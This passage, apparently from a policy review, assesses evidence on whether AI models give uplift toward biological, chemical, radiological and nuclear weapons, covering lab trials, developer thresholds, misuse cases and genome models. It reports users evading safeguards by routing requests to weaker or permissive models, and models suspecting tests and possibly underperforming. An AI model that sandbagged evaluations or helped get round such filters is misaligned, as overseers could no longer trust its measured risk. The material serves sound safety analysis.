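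In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants' poorly written requests contributed to the problem, because the mid-2025 models handled them badly. AISI had seen a related weakness in its own tests, where models could find genetic sequences online but failed to put them together in the right order.

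In this one task, more of the people who ordered materials failed because of a bad design than because they lacked hands-on skill. Lack of skill was still a serious barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a sound design did not succeed. The counts cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether AI made people's designs worse. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups ordered correct materials at similar rates, but Rodriguez and colleagues have now questioned the count behind that comparison.

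### How hard hands-on skill is to acquire

The wider dispute about tacit knowledge is over how long it takes to learn and whether AI can teach it. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes biology as a craft learned through apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on feel, and students sometimes try more than 50 times before it works. On this account, instructions have been published for decades and were never the hard part, so AI that finds and explains them faster changes little for now.

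Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They put learning to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, at weeks to months, and learning to work out why something failed when no manual covers the problem at years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

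Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Most of those people presumably had teachers and working laboratories, which are what Olvera says matters.

Hong's participants had nobody to teach them, so their results are more useful here, and they partly support each side. Pipetting proved so difficult at first that the organisers introduced a lower standard on the second day to let people move on to other tasks, which fits Olvera's account. The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because it supposedly depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it within eight weeks.

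If Jia and colleagues are right that beginners can learn the manual skills in weeks from videos and practice, AI doesn't need to teach them. A language model might instead supply the judgement that takes years to develop, since, as Sandbrink observed, an expert could put it into words. AISI reports that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting advice for laboratory experiments. But in the DNA assembly task, the models failed at a design question they could have answered entirely in text, so at least in mid-2025 they were unreliable at the kind of help that should suit them best.

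### A small effect or a missed one

The simplest reading of Hong's trial is that AI adds little, and the trial does make very large effects unlikely for the models and participants it tested. Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025, mainly from examples of model output, that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Hong's novices had a fully equipped laboratory and similar models without safety classifiers, yet about 95% of them did not complete even the core tasks.

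The results are also well below what some risk estimates assume. Righetti, who co-authored the trial, assumed in his earlier model of bioterrorism that a future AI would raise the number of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus from 200,000 to 2.2 million. If AI instead multiplied that number by 1.32, the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks, the increase would be 64,000. At the top of the interval, 2.35, it would be 270,000. These numbers only illustrate scale, since his scenario concerns a more capable AI and covers more of the work. But much of the estimated danger depends on an effect that nobody has yet measured in a laboratory.

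AI may still have helped somewhat. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and most secondary results lean towards a modest benefit.

How much the faster progress matters depends on why people stopped. If the AI users were simply further along when the eight weeks ran out, more time might have led to extra successes, but it would have helped much less if they were stuck on a step where the models kept giving them wrong answers. The notebooks suggest that many were stuck in this way, at least when assembling DNA.

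### Last year's models

AI's errors may not persist, because developers can correct them, unlike a beginner's poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mid-2025 models' consequential mistakes and handle poorly written requests much better. The researchers expect trials of newer models to find more uplift.

The newer finding is better evidence than a general rise in test scores because it concerns decisions on which real participants had failed. Scores were already high when Hong's trial began, yet not many participants completed the core tasks with help from o3 and the other models. The finding shows that models give better answers, but not that novices would act on them correctly. More than half of the people with a sound design still failed.

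Other results from 2026 are also limited because they don't come from novices working in a laboratory. In April SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological content filters disabled. The models exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's tests of knowledge. They also performed strongly on longer tasks that they carried out as agents, but those results were less conclusive.

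*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how software that lets a model plan its work and use other programs can make it more capable, and can even lead it to give help it would otherwise withhold. Hong's participants typed questions into ordinary chat windows, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or as a guide to what people could do with more specialised tools.

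No independent wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. This problem recurs because trials take so long. Hong's last laboratory session was in August 2025, and the results came out six months later, after more than a year of preparation. In METR (2026), one of the organisers is more hopeful and thinks later trials could move faster without losing rigour, now that people know how to run them. Unless they do, laboratory results will always be about models that people have stopped using, and anyone judging a new model will have to extrapolate from tests of its answers.

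### The people the trials leave out

Critics also object that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with no laboratory experience faces so many obstacles that removing a few may make no visible difference. A trained person faces fewer obstacles, can ask precise questions and can reject bad suggestions. If wrong advice was a large part of what held Hong's novices back, the same models might have been much more useful to someone who could spot it.

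Hong and colleagues give some support for this by contrasting their findings with recent demonstrations in which AI systems worked successfully alongside trained researchers. Such demonstrations don't measure how much the researchers would have achieved alone. In the trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped people grow cells. But every participant was close to a beginner at lab work, so this result is weak evidence about experts.

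Training also reduces the need for help. An expert who can spot a bad design may not have needed a model to produce a good one, so the AI may add little to their chance of success, however good its advice. Novices matter because they far outnumber people with specialist training, as in Righetti's figures. A government worried about a lone attacker has good reason to want trials with novices, but one worried about a state programme or a well-funded group would learn very little from them.

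Some people fall between the two, with a scientific education but no experience of the techniques they would need. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill such gaps. They know how to plan an experiment and read a paper, so they could check more of a model's output than Hong's undergraduates could, but they would still have plenty to learn from it. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme was one such person, having studied virology but not the handling of bacteria. No published wet-lab trial appears to have randomly assigned such people, or fully trained biologists, to work with or without AI.

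## What AI developers report about their own models

Most of the evidence about trained biologists comes from AI developers, and it covers only written plans. Developers run these trials mainly to decide whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. They set the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results themselves.

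### From test results to a declared threshold

A developer's safety framework usually describes each threshold by naming a kind of user and what the model would help that user do. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer uses substitutes, such as question sets, experts who probe the model for dangerous help, and sometimes a trial with volunteers. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub that it ran these tests on Claude Opus 5.5 without the product's extra safeguards, because the threshold concerns what the underlying model can do.

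A low test score can show that a model has not reached the threshold, but after a high score, someone at the company has to judge what a real user could do with the model's knowledge. Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on fixed pass marks and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of a set of third-party notes on its policies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this kind of help. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The wording for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold (CB stands for chemical and biological) comes from *CB Threat Models*, part of the same third-party notes, and the wording for CB-2 comes from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

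| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: standing in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
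| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None specific to novel weapons |

OpenAI and Anthropic assess what a model enables a person to do. Google DeepMind assesses expected harm, which also depends on how many people would make an attempt and how much damage they would cause. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

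Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Because this baseline stays fixed, gradual increases in risk across successive models don't go unnoticed. Anthropic's trials compare a model with the internet as it is now.

A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold, but the conditions of release change. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that it judges sufficient before it releases the model, and at Critical it must also have them during development. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers that check exchanges in real time. In 2025 it combined them with stronger security against theft of the model's weights, in a package called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore mostly a statement about which protections the company thinks the model needs.

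Other developers publish less. The main test in xAI's 2025 risk framework is how often a model answers forbidden requests, with a target of fewer than one in 20. This tests the model's safeguards but not how dangerous the model would be if they failed. Meta said it had run a trial with novices on Llama 4, its 2025 model, but gave no results. DeepSeek appears to have published no tests of whether its models can help with biological threats. These omissions are more serious because Llama 4 and DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards.

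### The developers' own trials

OpenAI's 2024 trial is now of historical interest, but later trials followed its pattern. OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, including a research version with weaker refusals. Participants wrote answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts scored them out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the PhDs and 0.41 for the students.

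These gains were not statistically significant. With roughly 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest effect, and the larger gain for experts may also have been due to chance. The result is still a reason not to assume that novices always gain the most.

The next trials showed larger effects. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which volunteers planned how to obtain a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

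A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a harder test, in which biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for a demanding virology task. Those who had the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. They also made fewer critical errors than people using earlier models, but still enough to make the protocols unworkable.

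Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes further trials with PhD-level biologists. In a comparison of 33 people, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

The ratios of 2.5, 1.97 and 1.7 come from tests with different tasks and participants, and a higher baseline limits how high the ratio can go. The decline therefore doesn't show that the models were becoming less helpful.

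Graders award marks for each part of a plan, so a score of 0.64 does not mean the plan has a 64% chance of working. A single fatal mistake makes a plan fail, however good the rest is. Suppose AI helps an expert fix four of five fatal mistakes. The score rises a good deal, but the plan still fails unless the expert notices the fifth while doing the work. An expert might well notice it, so unworkable plans from experts are less reassuring than unworkable plans from novices.

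These results strengthen the case that models help trained people, at least on paper. The Mythos Preview trial needed far fewer people than Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial to find a clear difference, because graders gave marks for partial progress.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

The first major declaration followed the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports that the company released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave novices dangerous help. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 definitely crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

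OpenAI took a similar step two months later. In June 2025 it forecast that its next generation of models would reach High, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research summary. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below the threshold.

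By 2026 the main uncertainty had shifted to how much models could help trained and well-funded users. *CB Threat Models* says Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. In June Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

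These two statements are compatible only because of how CB-2 is worded. According to ConductAtlas, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but Anthropic changed it to require that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists. Under the earlier wording, significant help for well-resourced actors might have been enough if it extended to novel weapons. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. He is right that it is harder to cross, since a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best scientist. A government can therefore learn more about state programmes from the June finding than from the verdict on CB-2.

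Anthropic reached the same conclusions about its next models. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In September, it did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Opus 5.5, then its most capable model on general release.

For known weapons, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that it had conservatively treated as crossing the threshold. For novel weapons, it relied heavily on experts who had tried to use the model as a research partner. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users outside the relevant field did not notice. Mythos 5.1 had shown similar weaknesses.

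That last weakness limits a novice more than a team with its own specialists, who could catch the errors. CB-2 now depends on whether a model can replace a leading scientist. The weakness is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can't, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't speed up such a scientist's work.

The verdict also depends on the opinions of a few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 from the public evidence, notes that the company relies on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it could find dated from May 2026. Expert judgement may well be the best available method for a question like this, but it is slow and hard for others to repeat.

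Anthropic draws conclusions about its smaller models from its larger ones. It ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and concluded that the model was below CB-2 because stronger models were. This inference is sensible if abilities rise and fall together, but they don't always. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test. Any mistake about the stronger models would also carry over to conclusions about the weaker ones.

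### What "precautionary" and "cannot rule out" mean

A developer's tests can show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above it, or be inconclusive. When they are inconclusive, the developer may say it "cannot rule out" that the model is above the threshold. This means that the developer no longer has convincing evidence that the model is safe on this point. It doesn't mean that a novice could use the model to build a weapon, or even that the developer thinks this is likely.

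"Precautionary" describes what the company does next, which is to apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed. This can make sense even when the company thinks it probably hasn't. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including lost customers and blocked research. Safeguards are worth having if

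*p* × *H* > *C*

If *H* is 50 times *C*, that holds whenever *p* is above 2%. One company might therefore take a precautionary step when *p* is 3% and another when it is 70%, and their announcements could read the same. None of the declarations above gives a value for *p*.

Such an announcement therefore doesn't prove that AI can help novices build weapons. Hong and colleagues found no large effect in the laboratory from a set of models that included Opus 4. This finding is consistent with Anthropic's statement about Opus 4, because a company can be unable to rule out an effect that later turns out to be small.

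Dismissing the announcements as publicity is also a mistake. A company that could rule out the danger for one model but not the next has learned something, even if only that its old tests have become too easy. The safeguards also cost it revenue, since they block paying customers.

Later declarations are less informative than the first ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 because it was about as capable as models already treated that way, and those comparisons lead back to models whose CB-1 status was never clear. Each step is reasonable, but the declarations are not independent confirmations. The label "CB-1" also sounds more definite than Anthropic's own statements. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold. In June 2026, it described the uplift that Claude Sonnet 5 would give to people otherwise unable to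 develop such weapons as limited, while noting its uncertainty.

Anthropic has been less willing to apply the precautionary label to novel weapons. It admits to growing uncertainty about CB-2 but has declared each model below it. It has still taken some of the precautions. Opus 5.5 and the general-release Fable models have broader biology safeguards, which also restrict research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower filters for known weapons. All of these models have the same official status, CB-1 but not CB-2, so readers can't tell from the status alone how strongly Anthropic protects a model.

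### Five cases among Anthropic's users

In September 2026 Anthropic published evidence from its own users, rather than from volunteers in tests and trials. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that the company's investigators found concerning. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

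| Case | What Anthropic observed | What its safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for help with a grant application for research that would enhance a virus, planned at a military research institute | Blocked the request |
| 2 | Several weeks of planning and analysis for research on a virus with pandemic potential | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A complete grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory | Did not block the work |
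| 4 | A state-supported project to develop medicines from toxins | Largely did not block the work |
| 5 | Work on redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block the work |

In the first case, the block stopped a request that came through a service used by dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same line of research, so Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a proposal. The service also sent some sensitive requests to more permissive models from other companies, so the scientists may have gotten help even when one developer's model refused.

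The researcher in the second case exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models would have blocked them. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mainly clerical. Of the five cases, this one gives the best evidence that safeguards reduce uplift, but the estimate is the company's own and has no comparison group.

Claude Opus 5 did much more in the third case. It drafted the application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the findings could also be useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one. The time it takes to write an application is a poor measure of uplift. The application described a laboratory with specialist facilities, whose staff could presumably have written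 one themselves. Claude saved them time, but nobody knows whether it made their experiments more likely to succeed.

Anthropic designed the filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so they let through the toxin projects, in which trained researchers were working on new compounds with mostly medical aims. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe some materials vaguely in progress reports. This is the most suspicious detail in either project, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for vagueness, such as protecting unpublished work.

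None of this shows that anyone was running a weapons programme. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Each project had a plausible civilian purpose. The users' efforts to conceal themselves are weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in a country Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for vaccine research.

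The five cases are also not representative, because Anthropic picked them as notable examples. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

News coverage made the findings sound firmer. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to several potential plots, though it also quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on how ambiguous the cases were. The headline's "blocked" fits the first case best. In three of the five cases, the filters largely let the work through and Anthropic acted against the accounts afterwards. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) includes Anthropic's own conclusion that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological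 threats.

The cases don't show that the researchers are innocent either. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A secret programme and a university department could both look like this from the outside, and nobody can tell them apart from conversations with a chatbot alone. Anthropic withheld names, which protects people who may have done nothing wrong but also prevents outsiders from looking for other evidence.

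The cases show that trained scientists, some with links to military or state institutions, want these models enough to get round restrictions on their use. These scientists are much more like the experts in Anthropic's trials than Hong's undergraduates.

Since a filter can't reliably detect such users' intent, Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for everyone and has the additional biology safeguards, while Mythos is for approved users. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this arrangement for version 5.2, released on 9 November 2026.

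Meanwhile, Anthropic has been loosening the filters on the public version. In August it cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 5, the model that drafted the grant application in the third case, answers instead, with its own narrower filters.

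Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because it would fall whether the filters stopped fewer harmless questions or missed more dangerous ones. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous requests gets through. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If such suspicion also leads a model to perform below its ability, a low score would no longer be a safe reason to conclude that the model is below a threshold.

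## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and specialised biological models

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology. OpenAI and Anthropic set joint thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but the trials described above tested people on biological tasks. We therefore learn little about chemistry in particular when a model reaches CB-1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers biological and chemical risks in a single section and has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons.

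### Chemical weapons

The published measurements for chemistry are mostly tests of knowledge. One is WMDP-Chem, a public set of multiple-choice questions relevant to chemical threats. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts average 43.3% on it and that every frontier model compared scored significantly higher. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the same test for chemical weapons, although for biological weapons the developer also ran its small trial with people. The developer acknowledges that a higher score does not by itself show an ability to make or use a chemical weapon.

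The 2025 comparison also recorded how often models refused explicitly harmful chemical questions. DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% of them and Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3%, while Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, refused 92.7%. These rates reflect the models' safeguards and don't measure uplift. All three models are open-weight, so users can remove even Llama's refusals.

Written tests may still predict real ability better in chemistry than in biology. If Danzig is right that a trained person can follow a chemical recipe, good written advice is less likely to fail in the lab. The Norwegian bomb-maker in Brent and McKelvey is a better example for chemistry than for biology, but he succeeded before modern AI existed. His case may therefore mean that people can already do more in chemistry without AI, which would leave less for AI to add.

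A controlled trial could help settle this. No wet-lab trial of AI help with chemical weapons appears to have been published, but Gupta and colleagues included chemistry in their trial of written plans. Amazon staff ran the trial with the firm Nemesys Insights, using an unnamed pre-release model. It appears to be the only controlled trial with separate results for all four weapon types. The last two columns of the table below give the lowest of the expert panels' average estimates for plans that people wrote or revised with AI.

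| Weapon type | Material uplift | AI-assisted plans rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not assessed |

Experts rated the instructions in most AI-assisted chemical plans as expert-level, but AI did not make the plans materially better than those of people with only a search engine. This fits the view that much of the useful information is already public. AI improved the operational side of chemical plans, such as avoiding detection, when people revised earlier work. That gain only approached the threshold, and some of it may have come from the extra day.

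Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts worked on a mixture of CBRN tasks and AI gave no significant uplift. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say Anthropic's assessments had no control groups. Even if this trial had one, it tested Claude 3, which is far weaker than current models, and a combined result can't show whether the effect on chemistry tasks differed from the rest.

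### Radiological weapons

The only positive result in the table is for radiological weapons, the type that public debate about AI mentions least. The radiological plans had the smallest groups of participants, so more data alone does not explain the result. The developers then added training data and filters aimed at the problem, and they report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. They have not published enough detail about the retest for outsiders to judge how large the improvement was.

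The result does not mean that radiological weapons have become the greatest danger, because a successful attack would usually do much less harm than a pandemic. The experts' 21% estimate for mass casualties is also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's view that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone. Part of the difference may be that the trial used a broader definition of radiological weapons and its scenario required at least 100 casualties. The experts may also have overrated plans that nobody had to carry out.

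Whether AI helps can also depend on the task. For at least one of the four weapon types, AI had significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether people wrote a plan from scratch or revised an existing one. A developer that tested only one of these tasks could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the model helps.

### Nuclear weapons and secrecy

The trial's nuclear task was about obtaining and smuggling nuclear material. Gupta and colleagues chose it because they regarded illicit acquisition as the main risk. They found no meaningful uplift, which is reassuring about that scenario, at least for the model they tested, but the trial did not cover help with weapon design.

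Controls on nuclear material limit what such help could achieve. Suppose a group has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting enough material, and a 10% chance of doing everything else. Its overall chance is one in 10,000. Even if AI raised the 10% to an unattainable 100%, the overall chance would be only one in 1,000. Advice could raise it further only by helping the group get the material, which is why the smuggling scenario was worth testing.

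This reasoning applies less well to a state that can produce its own material, because information about design could matter more to it. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* includes the counterargument that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot. That is a good reason to doubt that AI is necessary for a basic weapon, but a weaker reason to dismiss AI help that saves a state time or that contributes to more advanced designs, which remain secret.

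Secrecy also makes such help hard to measure in public. A company can't grade answers about classified designs if its staff aren't allowed to know the correct ones. A government can, but publishing the grades could confirm which answers are right, and publishing even the questions might show what officials consider important.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, is the best-documented example. NNSA experts began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The public accounts do not cover how well the models answered or whether they added anything to what a user could have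 found elsewhere.

In August 2025, Anthropic did publish information about a safeguard that came out of this testing. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, prepared at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates such conversations from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

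These figures come from artificial prompts, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The published percentages imply that nearly three-quarters were harmful, leaving perhaps 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Even a rate of 1% would matter in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. At that rate, if ten out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would correctly flag nine or ten of them but also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

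Anthropic did see false alarms once it began using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about current events. A second system reviewed several of these together and classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The company says the classifier performed well overall but gives no error rates for real traffic. None of these figures measure uplift, because a filter can detect dangerous questions without showing whether the model could have answered them.

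OpenAI also works with the US national laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes OpenAI researchers with security clearances reviewing how the laboratories use its models in nuclear security work. The arrangement covers safe use of AI inside government, and the announcement reports no test of how much the models could help an outsider.

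Secrecy now extends beyond nuclear tests. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The case for secrecy is strongest where a result would reveal classified science, and much weaker for a company's participation.

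### How specialised biological models differ from chatbots

The models in these tests answer in ordinary language, whereas genome language models, one kind of specialised biological model, produce genetic sequences. Evo, a family of genome language models, learned patterns from about nine trillion DNA letters, much as ChatGPT learned patterns from text (The New York Times, 2026).

Unlike a chatbot, a genome model outputs a long string of letters that a beginner can't interpret, with no instructions. The user needs to know what to request, how to choose among the results, and how to make and test them. Trials with novices are therefore a poor way to assess these tools. It is more useful to measure what share of the designs work and how much better they are than those a specialist could produce by other means.

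In a 2026 podcast, Guerra of RAND divided the risks of AI in biology into uplift, the evasion of biosecurity controls, and the creation of weapons unlike anything in nature. Chatbots are the main concern for uplift, while specialised models matter more for the other two. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* gives an example of evasion. In 2025, Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The suppliers' software was then patched to reduce the weakness.

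### Viruses designed by a genome model

The clearest evidence that AI can design something new and alive, or nearly alive, was published in *Science* in August 2026. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used Evo to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues) reports that 16 of the designs worked. According to the New York Times, the researchers built and tested 285, so about 6% succeeded. Some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural virus used as their template.

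This result involved a complete virus, not just a single protein, and it held up in the laboratory. But the viruses were not radically new. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks notes that only designs at least 92% identical to a known virus survived. According to Simon Jackson, a phage researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, half of the working viruses had also picked up mutations, so evolution may have helped make them work.

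How much the model contributed is also uncertain. A reviewer of the earlier preprint objected on PREreview that it lacked explicit baselines, so it was difficult to tell how much the model improved on other ways of generating variants. This is the same problem of measuring uplift, except that the baseline is another design method instead of a search engine.

None of the viruses can infect people. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi from Evo's training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The dispute is over how far this result is from designing a human pathogen.

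Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, sees less risk from specialised biological models than from ordinary chatbots, because scientists must test every design and most fail. He also doubts that the success rate will rise dramatically, because the available genetic data is limited. The War on the Rocks writer expects it to rise. In the related task of designing proteins that bind to a target, the share of designs that worked rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to half in 2025. If the success rate for virus designs rose similarly, a small team could do what now takes a large one.

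Proteins may be a poor guide to viruses, though. Binding to a target is a single property that a laboratory can measure directly. A virus must also copy itself, package its genome and work inside its host, and *From prompts to genomes* warns against treating a plausible sequence as evidence that it will do so. Testing is also harder, because a laboratory dish can show whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria but not whether a virus would spread between people. An attacker could therefore have thousands of designs and no safe or reliable way to find the most dangerous one.

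The similarity of the new viruses to old ones suggests that current models can't invent something wholly unfamiliar, but a modified version of a known human virus could still be dangerous. The War on the Rocks writer thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. On his account, the near-term danger is much like the older danger from engineered viruses, except that somewhat more people can do the design work.

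It is also unclear how long leaving dangerous examples out of the training data will work as a safeguard. Evo 2 is open, so others can train it further, and Scientific American reports that some have already adapted it to new tasks. Allison Berke of RAND told the magazine that researchers don't know whether a model needs examples of a particular virus to recreate it or could work from more general data. If general data is enough, removing those examples will protect much less than it seems to.

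Such precautions are voluntary, and developers make different choices. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model trained on viral proteins, reports that the makers of ESM3-open filtered viral sequences out of its training data. The developers of Protein Set Transformer kept some human viruses in theirs. They judged the risk of their own model to be low, perhaps rightly, partly because these made up only 0.2% of the viruses in the data. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the think tank CSIS argues that the US government's AI testing centre should evaluate these tools.

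### Whether one term should cover four weapons

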